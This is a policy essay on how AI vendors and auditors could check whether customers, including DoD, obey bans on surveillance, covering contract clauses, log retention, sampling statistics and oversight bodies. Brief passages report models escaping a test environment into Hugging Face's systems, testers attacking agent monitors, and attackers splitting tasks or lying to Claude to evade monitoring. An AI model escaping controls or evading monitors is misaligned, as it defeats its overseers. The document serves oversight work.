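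GSA dropped the broad license in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). If the final clause keeps that change, a vendor's ban on mass surveillance may well survive, because nothing in the clause would clearly contradict it. The vendor's means of checking compliance with the ban are at greater risk.

The March draft counted every prompt and output, including logs and metadata, as government data. The vendor could use this data only to perform the contract, to provide support, or for other purposes the contracting officer had approved in writing. The vendor also had to follow "eyes off" procedures, which allowed its staff to look at government data only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident. Staff had to log and justify each look in a record the government could see.

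The June draft, by Tillipman's account, has the same broad definition and narrow list of permitted uses. The final clause gives cloud hosts, support staff, security contractors and similar providers access "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026).

Both drafts left out technical data, such as token counts and processing times, unless it contained government information or "government usage context," a phrase neither draft defined. Tillipman pointed out that ordinary operating records, such as refusal patterns or a burst of activity at one office, can reveal a lot about an agency. She proposed a three-part test, and GSA adopted one very close to it.

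Under the final definition, "Government Usage Context" is a record, or a set of records taken together, that exists because the government used the model under the contract. It must also either show how the government does its work or give someone reasonable grounds to infer something significant that the government has not made public, such as what an office is working on or which methods it uses.

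That definition covers almost anything a vendor could use to verify a restriction, because a record too vague to meet it would usually not reveal a breach. For example, a vendor might store no prompts and only count surveillance alerts by office. One office normally produces about 12 alerts a month, and in November it produces 900. The number matters to the vendor because it suggests what the office is doing, which also makes it usage context.

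GSA had good reasons for writing the clause this way. Prompts can contain medical files or the names of informants, and a vendor can gain commercially valuable information by watching how agencies work. People who worry about government surveillance may not want AI companies reading government files either. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, called the final text "a stronger foundation for safeguarding government data" (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). Palantir had asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

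### Whether a vendor could audit use under the clause

A vendor can probably keep running usage classifiers, because they work without anyone reading the prompts. The difficulty begins when a classifier flags a prompt and an employee wants to read it.

The vendor could argue that looking for misuse is part of providing a secure service. The agency could answer that the chatbot it bought works whether or not anyone investigates the users, and that a vendor's policy cannot make access "necessary" when the clause overrides that policy. The agency seems to have the better argument if the rest of the contract does not mention monitoring.

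The vendor is in a stronger position if the statement of work includes a monthly review of surveillance alerts, because reading the flagged prompts is then part of performing the contract. Under the drafts, written approval from the contracting officer would also have allowed the vendor to read them. The March draft also let the parties to an individual order change the data-rights provisions by agreement. Each of these routes requires the agency's consent in advance, so the agencies a vendor most wants to check can refuse.

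Permission to look at government data might not be enough for a vendor to enforce a usage restriction. The March draft barred vendors from using government data to inform their "operations or other business decisions." Read literally, that could stop a vendor from relying on what it found when deciding whether to suspend the customer. GSA was probably thinking of sales strategy, and Tillipman describes the June version as a ban on "specified business uses." Still, a vendor would want the contract to explicitly allow using the data for enforcement. The March draft also required the vendor to delete all government data when the contract ended, so the vendor would have no data to check if a newspaper revealed a surveillance program six months later.

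Only the contractor has a duty to report violations. Under the final clause, it must tell the contracting officer within 72 hours about a material violation of the clause. The March draft put no comparable duty on an agency that misused the model.

The clause could still help with verification by helping agencies keep better records. The March draft required vendors to give the government tools for keeping detailed records of all processing of its data. It also required systems to summarize their intermediate steps, including where they had retrieved information. Such records would be excellent evidence of whether an office had run bulk searches on Americans. The agency would hold them, and its inspector general could ask to see them, but the vendor could not.

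### Three ways to give someone access

The government has several ways to let a vendor learn more without giving it control of the model or a copy of everything government users type.

| Option | What the vendor receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared vendor staff | Prompts and outputs, through a few people | The customer controls their access |
| Shared risk scores | Numbers without the text | A high score does not explain itself |
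| Sealed government logs | Nothing until an agreed examiner opens them | Someone must first have a reason to look |

Cleared staff can use context that a score doesn't capture. When they read a flagged prompt, they can often tell a search for missing soldiers from a search for protesters. OpenAI may already have this arrangement, but it would be more convincing if the reviewers were separate from the engineers who help DoD's users. The reviewers would also need to choose their own samples from the log, because a customer that picks them can leave out evidence of misuse.

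The vendor's reviewers also need a way to report to their employer. A reviewer cannot send a classified prompt to the company's lawyers. The contract could allow a short, pre-approved unclassified notice, such as "we have raised a concern under the surveillance term," with the details going only to people who hold clearances. DoD could also withdraw a reviewer's access, so the contract should require DoD to give notice and name a replacement within, say, ten days.

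A system like Claude Gov already records risk scores, so sharing them would be a small step. DoD could send the vendor a weekly table of the number of prompts and high scores from each office, with the offices identified by code names. If office R7 went from 12 high scores to 900, the vendor could ask why. The reason might be innocent, such as a training exercise about surveillance law.

The vendor would also need to check that the table was accurate. One method is to have a cleared tester enter 20 agreed prompts each month without telling the office that compiles the table. If those prompts normally get high scores but the table shows only three high scores for that week, the report is broken or has been doctored. This test would not catch surveillance spread across many prompts that each look harmless, because Claude Gov's scores apply to individual prompts rather than whole projects. Since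 people could infer government activity from the table, it would be protected data under a clause like GSA's and might be classified at DoD, so the customer would have to authorize its release.

The third option leaves the log with the government but makes it hard to change later. At the end of each day, DoD's system would calculate a hash of the log, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one letter. Each calculation would include the previous day's hash, linking the days in a chain. DoD would send only the hash to a third party, such as an audit firm, which could not work out from it what anyone had typed.

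Suppose a year later an employee alleges that an office tracked journalists in March. An examiner with the right clearance goes to DoD, recalculates the hashes from the stored log and compares them with the third party's copies. If someone had deleted 300 queries from March 9, the hashes for that day and every later day would not match. If all the hashes match, the examiner can read the March entries knowing that nobody has edited them since.

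A matching hash does not prove that the log was complete. An office could have used a second copy of the model not connected to the logger. The examiner can reduce this risk by comparing the number of logged requests with a separate count kept by the servers that run the model. If the servers answered 2.1 million requests in March and the log contains 1.9 million, DoD would need to explain the missing 200,000. The count is most useful when someone other than the office under suspicion keeps it. In a cloud deployment, that could be the cloud host.

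Sealed logs are probably the easiest of the three for DoD to accept, because the vendor gets neither control of the model nor a daily view of military work. They also meet the objection in Michael's missile example. But they can sit unread for years. Combining them with shared scores would help, because a jump in the scores would give the vendor grounds to ask for an examination. The contract would have to specify how large a jump is enough, who the examiner is, and how soon DoD must open the log. Without those terms, DoD could answer every request by saying it is under review.

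## Searching usage logs for violations in enterprise accounts

Commercial accounts should be the easiest place to verify a usage restriction. The customer sends its prompts to computers run by the vendor or a cloud host, which can log usage without security clearances or special access. But large customers can often arrange for the vendor to keep very little data, and vendors' own searches tend to look for hackers and weapons builders rather than paying customers that have quietly broken their contracts.

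### What vendors keep

The table summarizes the rules that five companies publish for business customers. Most were current in November 2026, while Microsoft's date from July 2025 and May 2026.

| Service | Default log | Ways out | Who may read flagged text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Approval for zero data retention or "Modified Abuse Monitoring" | OpenAI, but normally not for customers with either exemption |
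| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days, or 2 years for flagged text | Approval for zero data retention, with limits for the newest models | A small group of approved reviewers, for the newest models |
| Microsoft Azure | A sample of suspicious traffic, with no period given | Approval for modified abuse monitoring | Authorized Microsoft employees |
| Amazon Bedrock | Nothing for most models, up to 30 days for some | Zero data retention for eligible customers | AWS, for some Claude models |
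| Google Cloud | Suspicious prompts for up to 90 days, or all traffic for up to 30 days on some models | A negotiated master agreement, or approval from the model's maker | Authorized Google employees |

An API is the interface through which a business connects its own software to a model. According to *How long do you store my organization's data?*, when Anthropic's classifiers flag API text as a violation, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven. If the classifiers miss a breach, Anthropic normally deletes the text within a month. OpenAI keeps API logs, which can include prompts, responses and classifier results, on a similar schedule.

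Anthropic keeps classifier results even under zero data retention, so an auditor might learn that an account had set off 900 alerts but be unable to read the text that triggered them. Anthropic has less information about Claude Gov, because it cannot see that system's risk scores at all.

OpenAI lets approved customers choose the log retention setting for each project. A company could keep ordinary logs for its customer-service chatbot and none for a project that tracks people. Even for customers without an exemption, OpenAI lists no abuse-monitoring retention for some services, including audio transcription, so a firm could transcribe thousands of recorded phone calls without adding anything to those logs.

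Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* allows the company to store suspicious prompts to ordinary Gemini models, but only for customers on its standard online terms. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement, including many of Google's largest, are exempt by default. Organizations that can negotiate such an agreement are probably also the ones best able to run a large surveillance program.

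On Azure, Microsoft may select a sample of a customer's prompts and outputs for review after its software detects signs of abuse. An AI model usually does the review without storing the text, and Microsoft employees review it when necessary. They need a manager's approval for each request and can open only text that the system has flagged or linked to a suspicious pattern. Microsoft used to publish a 30-day retention limit. Simon (2025) pointed out that the figure had disappeared from the page in a question on Microsoft's forum, *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*.

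Customers with modified abuse monitoring avoid both storage and human review. Microsoft warns that detection "may be less accurate" as a result.

An auditor who asks Anthropic for a customer's Claude logs may get some of them or none, depending on where the customer bought access, even for the same model. The edition of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* for its European cloud provides for storing all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, and AWS does not share it with Anthropic. A customer that uses Fable 5 through Google Cloud, however, must allow Google to share the data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring.

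### Who receives the alerts

Vendors began asking for more data in 2026 because their models had become more dangerous if misused. Since June, Anthropic has required 30-day retention for its most capable models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks show up only across many requests, as when someone sends hundreds of variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. In a risk report quoted in Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*, the company said it expected the policy to be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention."

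By September Anthropic had a compromise. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the customer can keep the log in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys, while Anthropic's software searches a rolling window of traffic. Alerts go directly to the customer, and no Anthropic employee needs to review them. While Anthropic introduces the system, eligible customers can temporarily use Fable with zero data retention, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. On Bedrock they can do so until December 31, 2026.

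OpenAI previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in August. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI gets only its category and severity. OpenAI can use this information to decide whether to enforce its rules, but its staff cannot open the text unless the customer shares it.

Both designs work well when the customer is the victim. A bank wants to know if a thief is using an employee's password, and it has good reasons not to let a vendor read its clients' files. With a usage restriction, the customer may be the one breaking the rule, and Anthropic's system then sends the alert to that same customer. OpenAI's system would at least tell the vendor that something had happened. Anthropic's examples of what its software looks for are cyberweapons, biological weapons and stolen credentials, so a vendor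 that wanted to enforce a surveillance ban would probably have to add a classifier for surveillance.

OpenAI reserves a stronger power to withdraw a customer's exemption for particular models, store the prompts its classifiers flag and have people read them, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity." But it must first tell the customer in writing, so a customer that was tracking journalists could move the work elsewhere before the logging began.

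### The right to question a customer

None of this lets a vendor look beyond its own servers. For that it needs a term in the contract.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify how they use the service. Anthropic may suspend a customer it reasonably believes is violating the usage policy. The power to suspend gives Anthropic considerable leverage, but a customer's duty to answer questions is weaker than a right for Anthropic to inspect the customer's databases.

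The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement, which the company replaced in January 2026, also allowed suspension for violations. Its clause on audit reports let customers request reports from audits of OpenAI's own security. AWS may email questions to the address on the account and suspend customers that do not reply. Google's staff may also ask for clarification.

Microsoft has the broadest audit right of the five. A copy of its customer agreement on the British government's contracts website requires customers to keep records about the products they use and lets Microsoft verify compliance at any time, on 30 days' notice and at its own expense. Microsoft may also bring in an independent auditor. Software companies have long used clauses like this to count licenses. Because the clause covers the whole agreement, Microsoft could try to use it to check what a customer did with a model,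 though the customer would likely dispute how far the auditor could go.

### Preparing the search

Suppose a data-analytics company has 1,000 accounts and sends 10 million prompts a month under a contract that bans mass surveillance of Americans. The vendor has agreed to let an auditor read the log.

The auditor first turns the ban into instructions that two reviewers would apply the same way. A prompt might count as a violation if it asks the model to find, link or summarize location or communications records about identifiable Americans, and the project has no approved reason on file. Two reviewers then label the same 200 prompts separately. If they disagree about 40, the definition is too vague, and searching more logs won't fix it.

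The auditor must then confirm that the log is complete. The customer's invoices should name every account and project, including any it bought through a cloud host. The auditor checks the retention setting for each one. On Azure, a setting called "ContentLogging" appears with the value "false" when Microsoft has turned off storage for abuse monitoring. Microsoft offers it so that customers can confirm their privacy, but an auditor can use it to find the accounts with missing text.

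Next the auditor compares the number of requests in the log with the number the vendor billed for. The customer may also have its own records to compare. AWS recommends that Bedrock customers store logs of their model calls, and Google Cloud's *Agent Platform audit logging information* describes records of "who did what, where, and when." According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, Google's fuller log of requests and responses is off by default. The contract should therefore require the customer to turn it on before the audit period starts.

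If the vendor keeps text for 30 days and the auditor comes once a year, a one-day surveillance job has about an 8% chance of still being in the log when the auditor checks. The parties can either keep the text for a year or run the audit every month.

### Sampling and false alarms

The simplest search is to read a random sample. Let *p* be the share of prompts that violate the restriction, *s* the chance that a reviewer recognizes a violation when reading one, and *n* the number of prompts in the sample. Each prompt then has a chance *ps* of exposing a breach, and the chance of finding at least one is

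1 − (1 − *ps*)^*n*.

If the company sends 100 violating prompts a month out of 10 million, *p* is 1 in 100,000. Even with perfect reviewers, the auditor has to read about 300,000 prompts for a 95% chance of finding one violation. At 30 seconds each, that takes 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. If reviewers recognize only 80% of violations, the auditor has to read about 375,000 prompts.

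Smaller samples can miss many violations. An auditor who reads 1,000 prompts and finds no violations can say, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.3% of prompts are violations. This customer could still have up to almost 30,000 violations a month.

A usage classifier reduces the number of prompts that reviewers have to read. Suppose it catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent prompts. Over the whole month, it would produce about 90 true alerts and 10,000 false ones. Fewer than 1 alert in 100 would be real, so a vendor that suspended customers over a single alert would nearly always be wrong.

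For an auditor, though, the alerts are much more useful than the raw log. Reading 10,000 random prompts would give an auditor about a 10% chance of finding a violation, while reading 330 random alerts, which takes less than three hours, would give about a 95% chance.

The auditor can do better still by counting alerts per account. If the 1,000 accounts send 10,000 prompts each, an innocent account gets about 10 false alarms a month. An account that sent all 100 violating prompts would get about 100 alerts and stand out. But in practice some innocent accounts get more false alarms than others, because a personnel office that works with names and addresses all day will set off far more of them than the marketing department. A customer can also spread the violating prompts over 100 accounts, which adds only about one alert to each, too few to stand out.

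The 90% figure needs testing too. The auditor can write 100 violating prompts of different kinds, mix them into the traffic and count how many the classifier catches. If it catches 90, its true detection rate for prompts like those is probably between 83% and 94%.

Such tests can still mislead, because a classifier's misses are not independent. If they were, a classifier that misses one violating prompt in ten would miss all of three such prompts only once in a thousand times. But an office that replaces every name with a number may evade the classifier every time, even over 10,000 prompts. The auditor should therefore also read some prompts the classifier passed, chosen from projects that handle location or phone data.

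### Reading, asking and recording

A person then reads each alert and the conversation around it. Vendors rightly restrict this step, because most of the text belongs to people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic's rules for its newest models are a reasonable pattern to follow. Reviewers can open conversations only through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag, and the system records each access in a log they cannot alter. The customer could use such a log to check that the auditor had not opened conversations without a reason.

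Many alerts will still be unclear after someone reads them. A request to list where 400 phones spent the night might come from a stalker, a disaster-relief team or a company looking for its own stolen handsets. To find out, the auditor has to ask the customer for the project file, the source of the data and the name of whoever approved the work.

Before questioning the customer, the auditor should have the vendor preserve the relevant text, because a 30-day deletion schedule will otherwise keep running while the customer drafts its reply. The auditor should also send the question to someone outside the team under suspicion. AWS, for example, sends inquiries to the email address associated with the account, which could belong to the person who ran the searches.

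Under Azure's published procedure, Microsoft emails the customer once it confirms that abuse has reached a threshold. Except in severe or recurring cases, the customer can usually explain or fix the problem before losing access.

The written finding should give enough detail for a reader to judge how much a clean result is worth. For the analytics company it might read:

The November log held 10 million prompts from 1,000 accounts and matched the billing total. The classifier caught 90 of 100 test prompts. Reviewers read all 10,000 alerts and found no violation, but they could not settle 14 cases because the customer did not supply project files. Two projects had zero data retention, and nobody examined them.

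A certificate containing only the words "no violations found" would omit the two projects, which might matter more than anything else in the audit.

### Traffic outside the logs

If the company runs all its surveillance through those two projects, the log the auditor can read contains no violating prompts. Then *p* is zero, the formula gives 1 − (1 − 0)^*n* = 0 for any sample size, and a better classifier would not help.

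The same holds if the customer uses a second vendor, a personal account or a model on its own computers. A customer that knows an audit is coming has a strong incentive to use one of these, so the auditor cannot assume that the missing traffic resembles the rest.

If an observer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a customer is breaching its contract, a clean result from an audit that would catch 95% of breaches lowers that estimate to about 1%. But if there is only a 30% chance that a surveillance team would have used a logged account, the audit has about a 29% chance of catching it, and a clean result lowers the estimate only to about 15%.

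### What vendors have caught

Vendors do find serious misuse in their logs, sometimes on a very large scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic reported that three Chinese rivals, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had trained their own models on Claude's answers, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with it. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million exchanges and DeepSeek for about 150,000. One network ran over 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated requests to hide it.

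That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which would not look unusual for a busy office. Anthropic identified the campaigns from patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods and synchronized traffic, and from network addresses and tips from other companies. This is good evidence that vendors can link accounts whose owners want to keep them apart, but weaker evidence that they would find a surveillance project of 100 prompts, since copying a model takes enormous numbers of similar requests.

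In November 2025, Anthropic reported a cyber-espionage campaign that used Claude Code, its programming tool, against about 30 organizations. The company had detected suspicious activity in mid-September and concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. Claude carried out an estimated 80% to 90% of the work. Anthropic banned the accounts as it found them during an investigation of about ten days, but the attackers had already broken into a few of the targets.

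OpenAI's reports include cases closer to what a surveillance ban would cover. In October 2025 it said it had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its policies since it began publishing such reports in February 2024. The users it had banned included some with apparent links to Chinese government bodies. One had asked for help with a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records to warn of the movements of Uyghurs and others. That request was easy to recognize because the user described the purpose. OpenAI could not tell from the prompts whether anyone built the system.

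A report from February 2026 shows how much a careless user can reveal. A person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked for help editing status reports, which described a much larger effort to harass critics of the Chinese government. Most of that effort had taken place without ChatGPT, and OpenAI learned of it from the status reports.

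These reports cannot establish a detection rate, because vendors publish what they caught and have no way to count what they missed. Most of the cases also involve criminals, foreign governments or people using false names. A vendor loses little by banning them, but it could lose a great deal of revenue by exposing a large customer with a signed contract.

### Clio and its successors

A vendor can use a model to look for patterns in private conversations without having staff read them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain, Handa and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind from Anthropic. Claude first summarizes each conversation, leaving out names and other private details. The system groups similar summaries, and Claude writes a title and description for each group. The system then drops groups with too few users and checks the remaining descriptions for private information. Analysts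 see a description such as "help with tax forms" and the size of the group, but not the conversations.

Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts used similar prompts. Clio also exposed mistakes in the company's ordinary classifiers, which had flagged job seekers' résumés because they contained personal information. A surveillance classifier would be prone to the same error.

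The privacy protections limit what an auditor can get from such a tool. A six-person team that tracks journalists may be too small to form a group, so the rule that protects ordinary users would also hide the team. Anthropic ran Clio on some business traffic for safety investigations and let only authorized staff see the results, but it excluded trusted organizations with zero data retention.

In February 2025 Anthropic described a related method for models that operate a computer. It summarizes each interaction, then summarizes the summaries, so that a reviewer can spot abuse such as a click farm, where each click is harmless on its own. The customer-controlled monitoring that Anthropic and OpenAI introduced in 2026 has a similar aim, but its alerts can cover traffic the vendor's staff cannot read. A neutral auditor could receive those alerts alongside the customer to check usage restrictions,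 though neither company's announcement provides for that.

### What the text does not reveal

Splitting up a task is the most practical way to evade a log search. The attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign gave Claude small technical jobs and told it that it was working for a legitimate security firm. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes the same problem, in which each request looks like ordinary research but the requests together suggest a cyberattack.

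Surveillance is even easier to split into separate requests. An analyst could ask one model to clean a table of phone identifiers, another to match two columns, and a third to write a summary of "subject 114." If all three requests go to the same vendor, software that compares them over several weeks might detect the connection. If they go to three vendors, each vendor receives only one routine office task and has no right to see the others' logs.

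Even a complete log may not show what a query was for. Other business records can sometimes help. In 2025, Microsoft used its own business records to review an Israeli military customer without reading that customer's content.

A company that releases a model's weights for anyone to download has no logs of how others use the model. Meta's license for its Llama models prohibited military use. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from institutes under the People's Liberation Army's main research academy, had adapted an early Llama model into a military tool called ChatBIT. They had trained it on about 100,000 records of military dialogue and intended it to help with intelligence and operational decisions.

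Meta said the army's use of its models was unauthorized and broke its policy. But the researchers had their own copy of the model, so Meta had no account to suspend and no prompts to search. Reuters learned about ChatBIT because its makers had described it in an academic paper.

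## Using outside auditors, certificates and secure hardware

AI vendors already pay many outside auditors, and in late 2026 they were hiring more. Almost all of these auditors examine the vendor, but usage restrictions bind the customer. A vendor can therefore pass every audit while a customer violates its contract by using the vendor's model to track journalists.

### Security certificates

Business customers most often ask for a SOC 2 report, which an accounting firm writes under the standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The firm tests a company's security controls and, if the company wants, its controls for things like privacy and confidentiality. A "Type 2" report covers how well the controls worked over a period, often six months or a year. At an AI vendor, the accountants might check that people who leave the company lose their passwords and that the system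 records who opens customer files. They do not look at what customers asked the model to do. Many reports also list controls that the vendor expects its customers to run themselves, which the accountants do not test.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, covers how an organization manages AI. A certification body checks whether the organization has policies, assesses risks and corrects its mistakes. The standard includes controls on keeping an AI system within its intended use, so if a customer such as an intelligence office sought certification, an auditor might ask how it makes sure that analysts follow the vendor's terms. But the auditor tests procedures, so an office with good procedures and one hidden project would probably pass.

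FedRAMP is the US government's program for approving cloud services. An assessor tests the provider against a federal catalogue of security controls, and agencies rely on the result when deciding whether to use the service. It is meant to protect government data from intruders and careless vendors, and it does so whether or not the agency is complying with a usage restriction.

These certificates can still help someone who searches usage logs. FedRAMP's controls cover recording events and protecting the records from tampering, so an approved service is more likely to have a reliable log. Accounting firms also offer a service called agreed-upon procedures, in which the client lists tests and the firm reports what it found, without giving an overall opinion. A contract could have a firm compare the gateway log with the project register every quarter. The comparison could detect a breach, but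 the customer would have to give the accountants access, and on a classified network they would need security clearances.

### Overseers who can enter classified programs

Large federal agencies, including DoD and the NSA, have inspectors general, who run teams of auditors and investigators and report to both Congress and the head of the agency. An inspector general can read the prompts, the project file and the analyst's email, including classified material. No private auditor has comparable access, so inspectors general are the best placed to find a forbidden use.

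In a 2007 review ordered by Congress, the Justice Department's inspector general examined the FBI's use of national security letters, which demand phone and bank records without a court order. Investigators read 77 case files at four field offices and found that 17 contained possible violations the FBI had not identified. Many of the findings came from comparing a demand for records with the paperwork behind it. An auditor of a surveillance ban in an AI contract would need to make the same comparison.

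Despite that access, inspectors general are not fully independent. The defense secretary can cite national security to stop DoD's inspector general from examining intelligence matters or operational plans, although the inspector general must then notify Congress. The president can also remove inspectors general, and in January 2025 President Trump dismissed DoD's and more than a dozen others.

Inspectors general measure an agency mainly against laws, regulations and its own policies. Suppose DoD lawfully bought location data and used a model to analyze it despite the vendor's ban on doing so. An inspector general might regard that as a contract dispute and not pursue it. DoD could copy the ban into an internal directive, so that anyone who broke it would also violate department policy. The vendor would still need a way to learn the result, because the inspector general's report might be classified.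 DoD could agree to request a yearly review and give the vendor a one-sentence unclassified summary of the outcome.

A congressional committee could also ask the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to review AI contracts, as GAO has reviewed the Defense Department's monitoring of weapons sent abroad. GAO can sue to obtain documents, but the president can block such suits over foreign-intelligence records, so GAO's access is weaker for intelligence work.

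The House and Senate intelligence committees can question officials about secret programs, but they have small staffs and depend heavily on what the agencies tell them. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programs, would be a natural choice to study AI surveillance. Trump removed three of its members in January 2025, which left it without a quorum.

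### Evaluators inside AI companies

In 2026 AI companies began letting outside researchers work in their offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines an embedded assessment as one in which independent evaluators get much the same access to a developer's systems, staff and documents as an employee. Regulators already station or send people on site in banking, nuclear power and meat production.

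METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, ran the first such assessment in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer METR and another group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the company's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The investigators could not query the model involved.

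Anthropic then agreed to a longer arrangement. It wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to close the gap between what it knows about its systems and what evaluators know. Six METR employees now work in its offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require some redactions.

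OpenAI announced four assessors in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its ongoing study of whether models try to undermine their developers' controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behavior. The other two assessors are METR and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models.

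| Evaluator and host | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models, including how much AI speeds up its research | Six staff with employee-like access |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models subvert controls in training, tests or internal use | Six staff for four months |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
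| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no payment from OpenAI |

None of the published remits covers customers' conduct. OpenAI's assessments begin with "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use," according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Charnock and colleagues also concentrate on how developers use AI internally. This focus is reasonable because models had recently broken out of the companies' own test environments, but an evaluator looking for misbehaving models will learn little about customers' misconduct.

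Giving evaluators a broader remit would help with commercial accounts, because they could search the vendor's logs. It would do little for Claude Gov, because evaluators with employee-like access still could not read prompts that are hidden from Anthropic's employees.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its pilot does not amount to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics say the evaluators have narrow assignments and cannot read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the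 arrangements.

The publication terms are more useful as a model for auditing a government customer. METR wrote its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) under older terms. Anthropic could veto the review, although it made no redactions, and the reviewers worked only from the company's own report. In November, METR published a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the study, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. But METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether they affected the findings.

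Transluce will similarly list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused, and will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. An auditor at DoD would face far more redactions than METR did, but with the same rights it could at least report that DoD had refused to open the gateway log, and could send its full findings to the congressional intelligence committees.

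### The White House accord

*AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.

The commitments were given deadlines in December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety and hire an external auditor by December 31. By January 31, 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls and should aim to have held an independent board committee meeting to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

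These commitments concern the safety of the companies' models and controls. An auditor might check whether OpenAI's classifiers recognize dangerous requests without asking which government office made them. The administration also seems unlikely to widen the scope of the audits, since Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for DoD, is a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the dates.

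The one question about usage restrictions that an auditor of the vendor could reasonably ask is whether the vendor acts on its own alerts. The auditor could take last quarter's surveillance alerts from government accounts and record how many the vendor's staff read, how many they raised with the customer and what happened next. This would test OpenAI's claim that it can verify its red lines at DoD, but it would not establish whether the customer had complied with the contract.

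An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large AI developers to hire a third party for an independent audit every year, as Charnock and colleagues note. The audit covers compliance with the law's own requirements, which include publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, but not compliance with usage restrictions in contracts.

### Companies that certify themselves

A Senate bill from Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would rely on large AI contractors' own statements, which the companies would certify every 90 days. It would apply to companies with DoD AI deals worth $100 million or more, according to Vincent. They would tell DoD who has access to their model weights, what security measures they use and how their models have evaded safeguards. They would report a national-security incident, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovering it, and a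 serious flaw or worrying behavior within seven days of finding that it is material.

The bill does not cover DoD's own use of the models, but its method would be easy to copy. A DoD official could certify every 90 days that no office had used a model for domestic surveillance. This would cost almost nothing, and the official would probably ask some questions before signing. Whether the certification can be trusted depends on what happens when one is false, and Facebook's experience with Cambridge Analytica is discouraging.

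In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, used a quiz app to collect Facebook data about the people who took the quiz and their friends. Facebook later estimated that the app might have affected up to 87 million people. Kogan broke Facebook's rules for developers by passing data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy.

In December 2015, the Guardian reported on Cambridge Analytica's use of the data. Facebook removed the app and demanded that everyone involved delete the data. Cambridge Analytica said in January 2016 that it had deleted it. Kogan signed a certificate of deletion that June, and Cambridge Analytica's parent company signed one in April 2017, but Facebook did not inspect anyone's computers.

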